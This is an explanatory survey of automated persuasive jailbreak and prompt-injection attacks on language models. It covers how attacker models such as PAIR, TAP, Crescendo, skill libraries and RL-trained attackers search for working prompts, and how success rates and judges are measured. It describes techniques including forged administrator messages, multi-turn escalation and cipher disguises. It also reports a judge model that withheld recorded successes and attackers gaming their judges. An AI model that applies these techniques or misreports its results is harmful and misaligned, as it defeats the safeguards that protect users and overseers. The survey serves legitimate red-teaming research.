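# Automated search for persuasive attacks on language models, and whether defenses keep pace

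## What an automated persuasive attack is and how its success is measured

An automated persuasive attack is an attempt by one language model to talk another into breaking its rules. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, and the businesses that deploy them add rules of their own. People have long looked for wording that gets around those rules. Since 2022, researchers have also used other language models to search for it by writing a message, reading the reply and trying again. Developers use such attackers to find weaknesses before a release, and outsiders can build them too. People disagree about whether defenses keep up, in large part because they define success differently.

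### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a company gives its chatbot a four-digit PIN and instructs it never to reveal the number. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an attacker that OpenAI built for its own use, includes tasks of this sort, which a short program can score. A second language model has the goal of extracting the PIN. Its first message is a plain request, which the chatbot declines. A judge, here a few lines of code that search the reply for the four digits, records a failure. The message, refusal and verdict all go back to the second model, which then tries another approach, such as giving a reason for needing the number or posing as a person entitled to it. The chatbot declines again but mentions that only staff may see the PIN, and the second model can use that remark in its next message. The loop stops when the digits appear in a reply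 or the permitted tries run out.

The attacker model writes the messages (some papers call it the "red-teamer" or "investigator"). The target is the model under attack, and the judge is the model or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success for the attacker. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe a four-step loop in which the attacker generates a message, the target replies, the judge scores the reply, and the attacker refines the message. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, find much the same structure in most attacks that adapt to a defense.

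An automated attack has also worked on a live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices over a chat service. Wallace and colleagues gave their attacker a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on. After trying many messages in the simulation, the attacker sent the real agent a message with forged details marking it as coming from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

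Attacks differ in who carries them out and against whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. The victim is usually the user, whose files or private data the outsider wants. Wallace and colleagues also describe "direct" prompt injection, in which the user's own message overrides an instruction from the company that deployed the model, as in the PIN example.

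Attacks also differ in the attacker's access to the target model. With black-box access, the attacker can send prompts and read replies, as any customer can. In some set-ups it can also see the probabilities the target assigned to the words in its reply. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's parameters, internal states and gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output.

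With white-box access, a program can use a different kind of attack. It starts from an arbitrary string, swaps the tokens (the word fragments a model reads) one at a time, and keeps the changes that make a refusal less likely. The result is usually gibberish to a human reader. The best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, used about 256,000 queries per goal in a comparison by Chao and colleagues, while their own attacker used at most 90. Their attacker wrote ordinary sentences, following instructions built on logical appeal, appeal to authority and role-play. A persuasive attack is of this second kind, and works by giving the target reasons, roles or social pressure. Not every readable attack is persuasive. For example, a request translated into Zulu is readable, but the translation gives the target no reason to comply.

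Attacking a system to find its faults is called red-teaming, and people first did this to language models by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write half a million questions for a large chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Plain prompting produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the question-writing model for each success, raised the rate above 40%, but the model came to rely on one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It learned only from scores, whereas the attacker model of Chao and colleagues also used the text of the refusals.

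### What an attack success rate counts

Nearly all of this literature reports an attack success rate, or ASR. The name is a little misleading because the figure is normally the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A researcher takes a list of, say, 50 forbidden requests, lets the attacker try each one up to N times, where N is the query budget, and counts a request as broken if the judge accepts any of the replies.

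Without N the figure means nothing. If every try has the same chance p of succeeding, and the tries are independent, then all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The probability that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

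| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

In the table, a defense that makes each attempt ten times less likely to work means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That may help a lot or very little, depending on how much each attempt costs.

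Unequal numbers of tries have distorted published comparisons of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for its new method and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient on the same target. The study sampled 392 replies per request for the new method and kept the best, but sampled only one for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Over 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, without using any attack. When asked once, the model complied with none of them. When asked 100 times each, it produced at least one reply that their stricter judge counted as a success for half of the requests.

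Attack budgets in the literature range from one attempt to 10,000, and studies also define success differently. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's announcement of the same work, gives the average success rate per attempt on one of its main measures. That average can be very low even when a high share of test cases are broken, because one success among many attempts is enough to break a case.

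The formula can mislead when applied to an average over goals, because real goals are not equally hard. Suppose attacks always succeed on one goal out of 100 and never on the other 99. The average chance of success per try is 1%, but the ASR after 100 tries is still 1%, not the 63% the formula gives. The results in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tend toward this pattern. Attacks succeeded on nearly every try for some goals, rarely for a long tail of others, and never in 100 tries for a large share. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the formula holds for each goal alone, but the average over goals improves much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, because so many goals have a tiny chance of success per try.

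*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) turns this into a forecasting method. It models how the chance of success varies across goals with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When the number of tries, N, is large, the share of goals for which every try has failed shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). For example, if α were 0.3, ten times as many tries would only halve that share.

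An attacker that learns from replies, by contrast, does better than the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N predicts. Wallace and colleagues gave the same attacker equal numbers of queries, either as separate fresh starts or in a sequence where it saw each reply before trying again. The sequential version broke more test cases, and its lead tended to grow with the number of queries. A clever attacker should therefore beat the formula, though it is a surprisingly strong baseline.

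### How judges err

All these numbers also depend on how success is judged. Deciding whether a chatbot's response gives real help with a crime is harder than checking it for a PIN, and researchers mostly use another model or a list of refusal phrases to decide.

Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks with several judges. Translating requests into languages such as Scots Gaelic and Zulu succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 replies they read from those selected for one target, 31 neither refused nor answered the request but only translated it back into English.

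Scoring instructions can also make a judge too lenient. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) found that a widely used rubric treated discussing a topic as complying with a harmful request. Only 66.5% of the successes it reported were real according to human labels. Rewriting the rubric raised that to 91.3%. Judges can also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 replies with human labels. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the true successes but raised a fair number of false alarms, while three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%.

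For a single try, the effect of such errors is simple to write down. If the true success rate is a, the judge recognizes a share t of real successes, and it wrongly accepts a share f of failures, then on average

measured ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. One system scores 60% because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes than successful attacks as failures. The other scores 46% because the judge makes the second kind of mistake more often.

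Repeated tries make false alarms much worse. If a target never yields but the judge wrongly accepts one refusal in a hundred, then over 100 independent tries per goal the judge will report success on 63% of goals, by the arithmetic above. Something like this seems to happen in practice. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR, which relied on making many tries, dropped to last place after correction.

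In the same audit, other judges performed close to chance, but the sample included only replies that one judge had already flagged. These are the hard cases, and the sample left out plain refusals, which judges mostly get right. The result doesn't discredit the whole literature. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand and still found success rates above 90% against most of the defenses they tried. But a modest gap between two methods deserves little trust when only an automated judge has scored the replies.

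The same judge can give the attacker feedback during the search and produce the published score afterwards. An attacker that optimizes against the judge that later grades it may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by scoring every reply with a judge that took no part in the attack.

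### What keeping pace would mean

An imperfect defense can still be useful. Defenses keep pace if the effort needed to break a system rises at least as fast as the effort attackers can put in. Researchers quantify this in three ways.

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR) at a fixed budget of attempts, tracked from one model to the next. It is easy to compute but discards a lot of information, including how many attempts an attack needed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hypothetical models, one that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%.

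They prefer to measure the effort an attack takes, borrowing the idea of a "work factor" from computer security. One version counts queries up to the first success. Theirs counts computation, including what the attacker model and the judge use, until the attack has succeeded on half the goals. This measure can show differences that success rates hide. Within ten tries, an attacker of the kind Chao and colleagues built reached 99% success against the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models and 97% against the largest, but succeeding on half the goals took 2.5 times as much computation on the largest. Part of that increase comes from the extra computation needed to run a bigger model rather than from greater resistance.

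Measuring an attack's computation doesn't capture its risk of being detected. Menon and Cheng (2026) observe in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that each query gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. They propose reducing the credit for a success by up to 20%, depending on how many extra queries it took. On one target, this cut an attacker's score from 60% to 48%. They chose the size of the penalty themselves and have not tested how well any real monitoring would catch such an attacker.

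Neither measure accounts for the defender's effort. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots the attacker's effort against the defender's, measuring both in computation. The defender's effort is the computation used to train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them (adversarial training). The attacker's is the computation needed to reach a set success rate, such as 2%. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the curve shows how fast the attacker's computation must grow as the defender's grows. At a slope of 1, the attacker must double its computation whenever the defender does, while at a slope of 0.5, a defender who uses a hundred times more computation forces the attacker to use only ten times more. This measure comes closest to what "keeping pace" means, but it requires knowing how much computation both sides used, which is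 rarely possible outside a laboratory.

There are four main views on whether defenses can keep pace with attacks. The first is that attackers keep the advantage because they can study a finished defense and tailor their search to it, as Nasr and colleagues did with twelve defenses. The second is that models will outgrow their attackers. Panfilov and colleagues' measurements suggest this, since attack success drops steeply once the target is more capable than the attacker. The third, which Wallace and colleagues are pursuing, is that defenders can keep pace by training each new model against an attacker that improves alongside it. The fourth is that no model will resist every message, so protection has to come from outside the model, through monitoring, filters and limits on what it can do.

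## How attacker models search for prompts that work

The simplest attacker models follow written instructions and revise one message at a time. Later ones reuse methods that worked on earlier requests, and some update their own parameters through training. These later models usually need more computation or closer access to the target.

### Revising one message at a time

PAIR, the method of Chao and colleagues, involves no training, so the attacker model learns about a target only within a single conversation. Its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before anything else) states the goal, names a style of argument and gives examples of how to improve a failed attempt. With every new message, the attacker must also write a short assessment of how the attempt compares with earlier ones, since models tend to do better when they reason in writing.

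The attacker model's context includes the full history of messages, replies and scores. The target receives each message as the start of a new conversation, so it can't detect repeated attempts at the same request.

Whoever runs the attack must also decide how to divide the query budget. Running N separate streams of K messages each takes at most N × K queries. Chao and colleagues found that many short streams worked well for PAIR and settled on 30 streams of three messages, which allows only two revisions per stream. PAIR's success therefore probably came more from varied starting points than from repeated revision. Wallace and colleagues, however, found that their attacker did better when it made attempts in sequence than when it started fresh each time, but they used a specially built attacker from 2026, while PAIR used an off-the-shelf model from 2023.

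That model, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded on 88% of 100 goals against the open model Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Successes against GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average, and a successful attack on Vicuna cost less than three cents. If anything, these rates are too low, because the judge used to score the attacks missed 47% of real successes and wrongly accepted only 7% of failures. Chao and colleagues chose it after comparing six possible judges with the majority vote of three human annotators.

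*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) turns PAIR's single chain of revisions into a tree. In each round of its method, TAP, the attacker writes several variants of every message kept from the previous round. An evaluator model discards the variants that are unlikely to work, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and only the highest-scoring messages go on to the next round.

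On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while the best earlier method succeeded on 60% with 37.7. Mehrotra and colleagues then removed one component at a time. With a single variant per round, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Branching therefore raises the success rate, and pruning reduces queries to the target by shifting work to the attacker's own models. Using fewer queries matters most when an operator is watching for repeated attempts.

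### Spreading the request over a conversation

PAIR and TAP try to get the whole answer with a single message. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, described Crescendo, an attack that builds up to its goal over several messages. It opens with a harmless question on a related subject, and each later message refers to the target's last reply and asks for a little more. They compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one.

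Crescendo is hard to filter because the objectionable material comes mostly from the target's own replies, while each user message looks innocent by itself. When the target refuses, the attacker edits the question and resubmits it, which removes the refusal from the conversation. Russinovich and colleagues succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of task and system, working by hand with at most four attempts per task. In two of the successful cases, both on Gemini, a separate output filter caught the text after the model had written it.

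Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack by having a language model write the questions and respond to refusals. This version did 29–61% better than earlier methods on GPT-4 and 49–71% better on Gemini Pro. GPT-4 also judged whether each attack had worked. It sometimes wrote that the target had completed a forbidden task but did not record a success, on the grounds that doing so would break its own rules. The researchers therefore added a second round of judging to review the first judge's reasoning.

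A defense that works on single messages can fail against multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines a model hardened with "circuit breakers", a kind of training that disrupts the internal states leading to harmful output. Earlier work had found that this training cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks, with up to ten turns and ten backtracks each, succeeded 54.2% of the time according to the automated scorer. The scorer's judgments didn't always match the researchers' definition of success, so the true figure may be lower, but the researchers confirmed by hand that such attacks worked.

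Both kinds of attacker originally depended on a procedure that people had designed, but newer models need less of this guidance. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, try to jailbreak nine widely used models in multi-turn conversations. The researchers conclude that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts.

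### Storing methods that worked

A message that works once may not work again, because models choose their words partly at random. When Gautam and colleagues sent messages that had worked on two OpenAI models a second time, about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. Each message is also written for a particular request, so several 2026 systems store the method and write a new message each time.

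*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores each attack method as a "skill", a short file that describes what the method does, when to use it and how to apply it. The first 16 skills came from papers, code repositories and websites. Some are persuasive, such as role-play or presenting the request as historical or security work. Others only disguise the request, such as by encoding it or turning it into a code-completion task. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, applies the chosen skill to the request.

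The system has to decide which skill to try next. It could keep using whatever has worked best so far, but then it would never find out whether a neglected skill works better. Wen and colleagues rank skills separately for each category of harm with a standard formula for this trade-off, the upper confidence bound:

rank score = average past score + 0.45 × √(log N / n).

Here n is the number of times the system has tried the skill on that category, and N is the total number of tries of all skills on that category. The second term is a bonus for skills with few tries. With 100 total tries in a category, the bonus is about 0.48 for a skill tried four times and 0.14 for one tried 50 times. The system picks skills with no tries first.

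Wen and colleagues updated the 2023 results by rerunning the older methods under equal budgets against eight targets, most of them recent. They used two standard lists of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400). With at most ten queries per request, average success rates on AdvBench were 32.7% for PAIR, 70.9% for TAP and 72.0% for the skill library. The skill library's lead over TAP was larger on HarmBench, at 68.1% to 54.6%. It also needed fewer queries, about four per request on AdvBench compared with TAP's 5.6.

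Trying the skills in random order still gave 63.9% on AdvBench and 60.7% on HarmBench. An attacker that works through a varied list of known tricks, without learning from its failures, therefore beat PAIR by a wide margin on both benchmarks and beat TAP on one. Ranking the skills added seven or eight points. The skills overlapped only partly, since the best single skill for each target and benchmark covered 54.0% of requests and all 16 together covered 72.6%. Storing strategies doesn't guarantee strong results, though. AutoDAN-Turbo, an older system that collects strategies from its own experience, averaged about the same as PAIR on AdvBench and ten points lower on HarmBench.

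After the first pass, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, looks for patterns in the failed attempts, then revises a skill, combines several or writes a new one. The system uses the new skills to make up to 20 more attempts at each request that hasn't yet succeeded. Wen and colleagues report that this raised the success rate on AdvBench from 56.7% to 74.2% across five targets, but any attacker would benefit from 20 more tries. The table compares the gains, with averages for PAIR and TAP calculated from their results on each target.

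| Method | AdvBench, 10 queries | AdvBench, 30 queries | HarmBench, 10 queries | HarmBench, 30 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 33.2% | 46.5% | 33.2% | 43.5% |
| TAP | 62.8% | 75.1% | 39.8% | 51.1% |
| Skill library, with new skills after query 10 | 56.7% | 74.2% | 54.5% | 67.9% |

Older methods gain most of the same improvement from extra tries alone. On AdvBench, the remaining 5 points or so come entirely from one target, GPT-5.4, where the new skills raised success from 13.9% to 62.5% while TAP rose only from 19.6% to 28.5%. On the other four targets, TAP gained more from the extra tries than the skill library did. New skills seem to help most where the old ones have nearly stopped working.

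The system accepts a new skill if it breaks just one request that no earlier skill had broken. A skill could pass this lenient test by luck or through a judge's mistake. Wen and colleagues tested seven of the most productive new skills on requests not used to develop them. A single try succeeded 36.2% of the time on the models for which the system had developed the skills, so luck alone does not explain the success of at least these seven.

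### Rewriting the attack program

A skill library still runs inside a fixed program, which decides how to choose skills and what to do with the results. In Gautam and colleagues' system, AutoRISE, the attacker is a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code) that can change this program too, by editing the file that generates attacks. A separate program, which the agent can't alter, then runs the new version against the targets for five minutes and returns a score with details of what worked. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved and undoes it otherwise. Either way, it logs its hypothesis and the result for later rounds.

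Success makes up 60% of the score. The rest rewards varied messages, novelty compared with recent rounds, and coverage of different harms and targets. Rewarding success alone would encourage the agent to repeat one trick, as the early attacker built by Perez and colleagues did.

To test how much freedom helps, Gautam and colleagues ran the agent under three sets of rules, each for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. An agent that could only adjust numbers, such as how often to use each technique, succeeded on 46% of attempts in the later rounds. One that could also add new techniques in words reached 64%, and one with full control of the program reached 79%. The best single rounds of the last two were closer, at 83% and 85%. Full control mainly helped the agent keep producing varied messages. Each technique added in words produced varied messages for only a round or two, while the unrestricted agent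 wrote code that combined several techniques and chose among them by the type of request. The comparison covers only GPT-4.1, which is not an especially resistant target.

Against two harder targets, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the initial techniques stalled at a success rate of 1–2%. The agent then found two more techniques, which accounted for 97% of its successes over 150 rounds. One hides the request in a cipher, and the other places it after a long series of harmless questions and answers. Neither gives the target a reason to comply. The messages collected from this run reached an average success rate of 12.2% on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini. This run and a second one against easier targets together cost $116, took about 15 hours, and used only ordinary paid access to the models.

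Coding agents can also invent gibberish attacks. In *Claudini*, a 2026 ICML paper, researchers gave agents more than 30 existing white-box methods and a fixed computing budget for testing new ones. The best new method had a success rate of up to 80% on dangerous requests to an OpenAI safety model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

### Training the attacker

All of these attackers keep what they learn in text or code. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's parameters, so that it becomes more likely to write the kinds of messages that earned high scores. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, set out the framework that much of this work now uses. A written rubric r describes the behavior the researcher wants to see. The attacker, with parameters θ, writes a prompt x, the target M produces a reply y,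 and a judge gives the pair a score S(x, y). Training looks for the θ that maximizes the expected score:

maximize E[S(x, y)], where x ~ π_θ(· | r) and y ~ p_M(· | x).

π_θ(· | r) is the attacker's probability distribution over prompts, given the rubric, and p_M(· | x) is the target's distribution over replies, given the prompt. The expectation averages over both because the attacker and the target each choose their words partly at random. Training changes only θ, the attacker's parameters. OpenAI's GPT-Red also learns by reinforcement, but its targets learn to resist it at the same time.

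In a common version of the training, the attacker writes a group of prompts for the same goal and the judge scores each reply. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average and makes the attacker more likely to write the prompts that scored above it. If the target refuses every prompt, all the scores are zero, so none is above average and the attacker learns nothing. This is called the sparse-reward problem. If one prompt in 10,000 succeeds, a group of 64 will contain a success in only about one of every 157 training steps.

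The same difficulty appears in much simpler settings. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies small language models trained on a puzzle in which the best decision is known exactly. When the right move was initially rare, the model in each training run learned it either for every version of the puzzle or for none. The models never learned one move with the original amount of experience, but could learn it with four to eight times as much. An attacker's failure in training is therefore weak evidence that the target is secure, since the attacker may just have had too little training to find its first success.

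### Rewarding near misses

One way around the problem is to use a reward that distinguishes between failures. Two prompts may both produce refusals every time, yet one may bring the target much closer to answering. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed the propensity bound, or PRBO, to measure this. In its profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the lab describes PRBO as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's replies satisfy a criterion written in ordinary language.

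The method uses a modified copy of the target that shows the behavior more readily. The copy answers the attacker's prompt, the judge scores the answer, and a correction then accounts for how likely the original target would have been to write the same answer. If p is the original's distribution over replies and q the copy's, then for any positive score S

log E_p[S(x, y)] ≥ E_q[log S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)].

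The left side is the logarithm of what the attacker wants to increase, and it is hard to estimate because successes under p are rare. The right side can be estimated from the copy's replies alone. The inequality holds because the average over p equals an average over q with weights p/q, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

Suppose the copy gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.5 and the original gives it with probability 0.0005. The correction is log(0.0005/0.5), or about −6.9. If a better prompt raises the original's probability to 0.005, the correction rises to about −4.6. Direct training would nearly always see a refusal in both cases, but PRBO records the improvement. (Real answers are long, and the probability of any exact wording is minute, but only the ratio matters.)

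The bound can still be misleadingly low. If the copy phrases its answers in ways the original never would, the correction is large even when the original is likely to give the same information in other words. The method also requires the probability that the original assigns to a reply, which companies don't always reveal to customers.

### Starting with an easier target

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, leave the reward alone and make the target easier to begin with. They first train an adapter, a small set of changes to the target's parameters, on examples in which a model complies with harmful requests. With the adapter at full strength, the target rarely refuses. They can then weaken the adapter in steps. If W₀ stands for the original parameters and ΔW for the adapter's changes, the parameters at each stage are

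W = W₀ + α ΔW,

with α going from 1 to 0. Their standard curriculum has six versions of the target, at α = 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The attacker starts with the easiest one and moves on whenever its prompts reach an average score of 60 out of 100. Its scores drop with each harder version and then recover, and in the last stage it faces the original target.

The attacker was Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. The targets were Google's gemma-4-31b-it, with 31 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion. Both targets are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. All the goals were requests for dangerous technical instructions. A reply earned no credit merely for not refusing, and only a perfect score of 100 counted as a success in the final test. The success rates are per attempt, with a single reply to each prompt.

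Burzyński and colleagues first trained a separate attacker for every goal. They had 12 combinations of goal and target, counting gemma-4-31b-it with and without written reasoning as two targets. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12, while direct training and PRBO each exceeded 1% in only one. Against gpt-oss-120b, the curriculum's averages ranged from 26% to 61%. Results on gemma-4-31b-it varied much more, from under 1% to 50%, and some training runs found nothing.

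Burzyński and colleagues chose goals that favored the curriculum. Thousands of attempts by an untrained attacker had failed on these goals against the original target, but a weakened copy readily fulfilled them, so direct training was almost bound to struggle. The researchers did help direct training by first teaching its attacker to stop refusing to write attacks, since otherwise the attacker often learned nothing.

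They then trained one attacker on eight goals together and tested it on 39 others. The ranking changed:

| Training method | Held-out goals, gemma-4-31b-it | Held-out goals, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| PRBO | 60.0% | 62.8% |

PRBO did best on both targets, and on gpt-oss-120b direct training did slightly better than the curriculum. As Transluce's researchers had suggested earlier, a mixed set of goals probably works as a curriculum by itself, because what the attacker learns from succeeding at easy goals helps with harder ones. But two of the three direct training runs against gemma-4-31b-it achieved almost nothing, so nearly all of the 7.0% came from the third. That looks like the all-or-nothing pattern in the puzzle experiments.

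Refusals by the attacker explain at most part of PRBO's poor results on single goals. The attacker is itself a safety-trained model, and in those runs it often kept refusing to write attacks. But when Burzyński and colleagues tried removing these refusals beforehand on one goal, only one of three runs succeeded. Larger groups of prompts didn't help either.

The curriculum needs reasonably small steps. With only three versions of the target, at α = 1, 0.5 and 0, all three runs reached the original target but then failed against it. Eleven versions did no better than six. Moving to the next version at an average score of 20 instead of 60 made one run in three fail, while waiting for 90 nearly doubled the time needed to reach the original target. Training cost about $50 for a single goal and about $200 for several together, so small research groups can afford the method.

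Two things limit what these numbers show about real attacks. First, gpt-oss-120b was the judge in both training and the final test, and in some experiments it was also the target. When Burzyński and colleagues rescored a sample with five other models, different judges agreed on 78–90% of verdicts, and the others tended to score gpt-oss-120b's replies lower than it did. Second, the curriculum requires the target's parameters. Anyone who has those can make a copy that rarely refuses, and can ask the copy if they only want the dangerous answer. The method is therefore more useful to a developer looking for weaknesses in its own model than to an outsider, who would need the attacks to also work on a closed model. Not every curriculum needs this access. In Boundary Point Jailbreaking, another 2026 method, the attacker keeps the safeguard fixed and starts with garbled versions of the request, restoring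 the original text as the attack improves.

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* that researchers understand how to train attackers better than why trained attackers succeed. Burzyński and colleagues read some successful prompts and found that separately trained attackers had arrived at similar approaches. The attackers often gave the target the role of an expert or teacher and presented the request as coursework, research or quality control. In one run they followed from start to finish, the prompts were openly hostile at first and became more academic as the target regained its tendency to refuse. The attacker started with no library of such methods, so the reward alone was enough to steer it toward giving the target reasons and roles.

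### Training a general attacker

An attacker that works on only one kind of request is of limited use for testing a new model. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train an attacker that could take any goal described in ordinary language. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small model that had already gone through safety training.

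For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, suggested ways to disguise the request and wrote a scoring rubric. Combining these produced about 36,000 training prompts. The attacker received a reward of −0.2 if its output was too badly formatted to contain a usable attack, 0 if the attack failed and 1 if it succeeded. Using the target as its own judge during training generally worked better than using a separate small model.

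A safety-trained model can clearly become an attacker. On the kinds of goals used in training, the best version's attacks succeeded 85% of the time, up from 33.89% before training. On goals left out of training, many of which involved software, success rose only from 20.87% to 29.35%. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on these goals, so the choice of training target matters, and the version that did best on familiar goals was not the best general attacker.

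Harder goals explain only part of the drop from 85% to about 29%. A language model judged success on the familiar goals, while small programs judged the unfamiliar ones by checking for specific signs of success, so they could miss a success that took another form. On some goals every attacker scored zero because the larger model had drifted from the original goal when it wrote the examples, so the attacks aimed at something the program wasn't checking. There were also signs of overfitting, since success on some unfamiliar goals peaked after one pass through the training data, while three passes gave the best results on the familiar ones.

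Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied on average than those from the best trained versions. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it made some training runs collapse. In early experiments with a single goal and a simple program as judge, the attacker tended to learn crude ways of satisfying the program. Padmakumar and colleagues saw little of this when they used many goals and detailed rubrics.

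Other trained attackers have done much better on new tasks. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes one that tries to talk AI agents into misusing their tools, so success can be checked by looking at what the agent did. It succeeded on 67.0% of difficult tasks held out of training, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. These tasks, like the new ones in the curriculum experiments, were of the same general kind as the training tasks. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately chose new goals that differed from those in training, and the gain was only about 8 to 17 points. Training seems to produce attackers that are strong at one kind of task more easily than attackers that can handle any kind.

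## The view that attackers keep the advantage

Researchers who expect attackers to stay ahead start from the fact that a developer has to choose a defense before releasing a model, and attackers can then study that defense for as long as they like. Nasr and colleagues make this case most fully. The defender also has to stop every attack, since the attacker needs only one message that works. Much of this thinking began in research on image classifiers, where attackers could usually change each pixel only slightly, so researchers could say exactly which attacks a defense had to withstand. They can't do that for language models, because a message can be anything and nobody can list all the ways of asking for something.

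Security researchers also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. It guards against trusting a system that is safe only while its design stays secret.

According to Nasr and colleagues, most published tests of defenses for language models are much weaker than this. Many developers use static testing, in which they run a new defense against a fixed list of prompts that fooled earlier models. Others run a general-purpose attack such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, with a small budget and without adapting it to the defense. In adaptive testing, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defense.

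Tests with fixed attacks and tests with adaptive attacks can produce opposite results. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an AI agent works with simulated email, chat and travel bookings. Its standard injection text never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense, but an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defenses of different kinds. For most of these defenses, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. All the attacks repeated a loop of proposing messages, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the method. They fall into four families, which differ mainly in how they generate new messages.

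Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, unreliable on text and tried them on only one defense. For the reinforcement learning attacks, they took a model with no safety training and gave it the section of each paper that explains the defense. In each session, the model made five attempts at a goal, reading the reply and the score after each one. They then trained the model on 32 sessions per goal.

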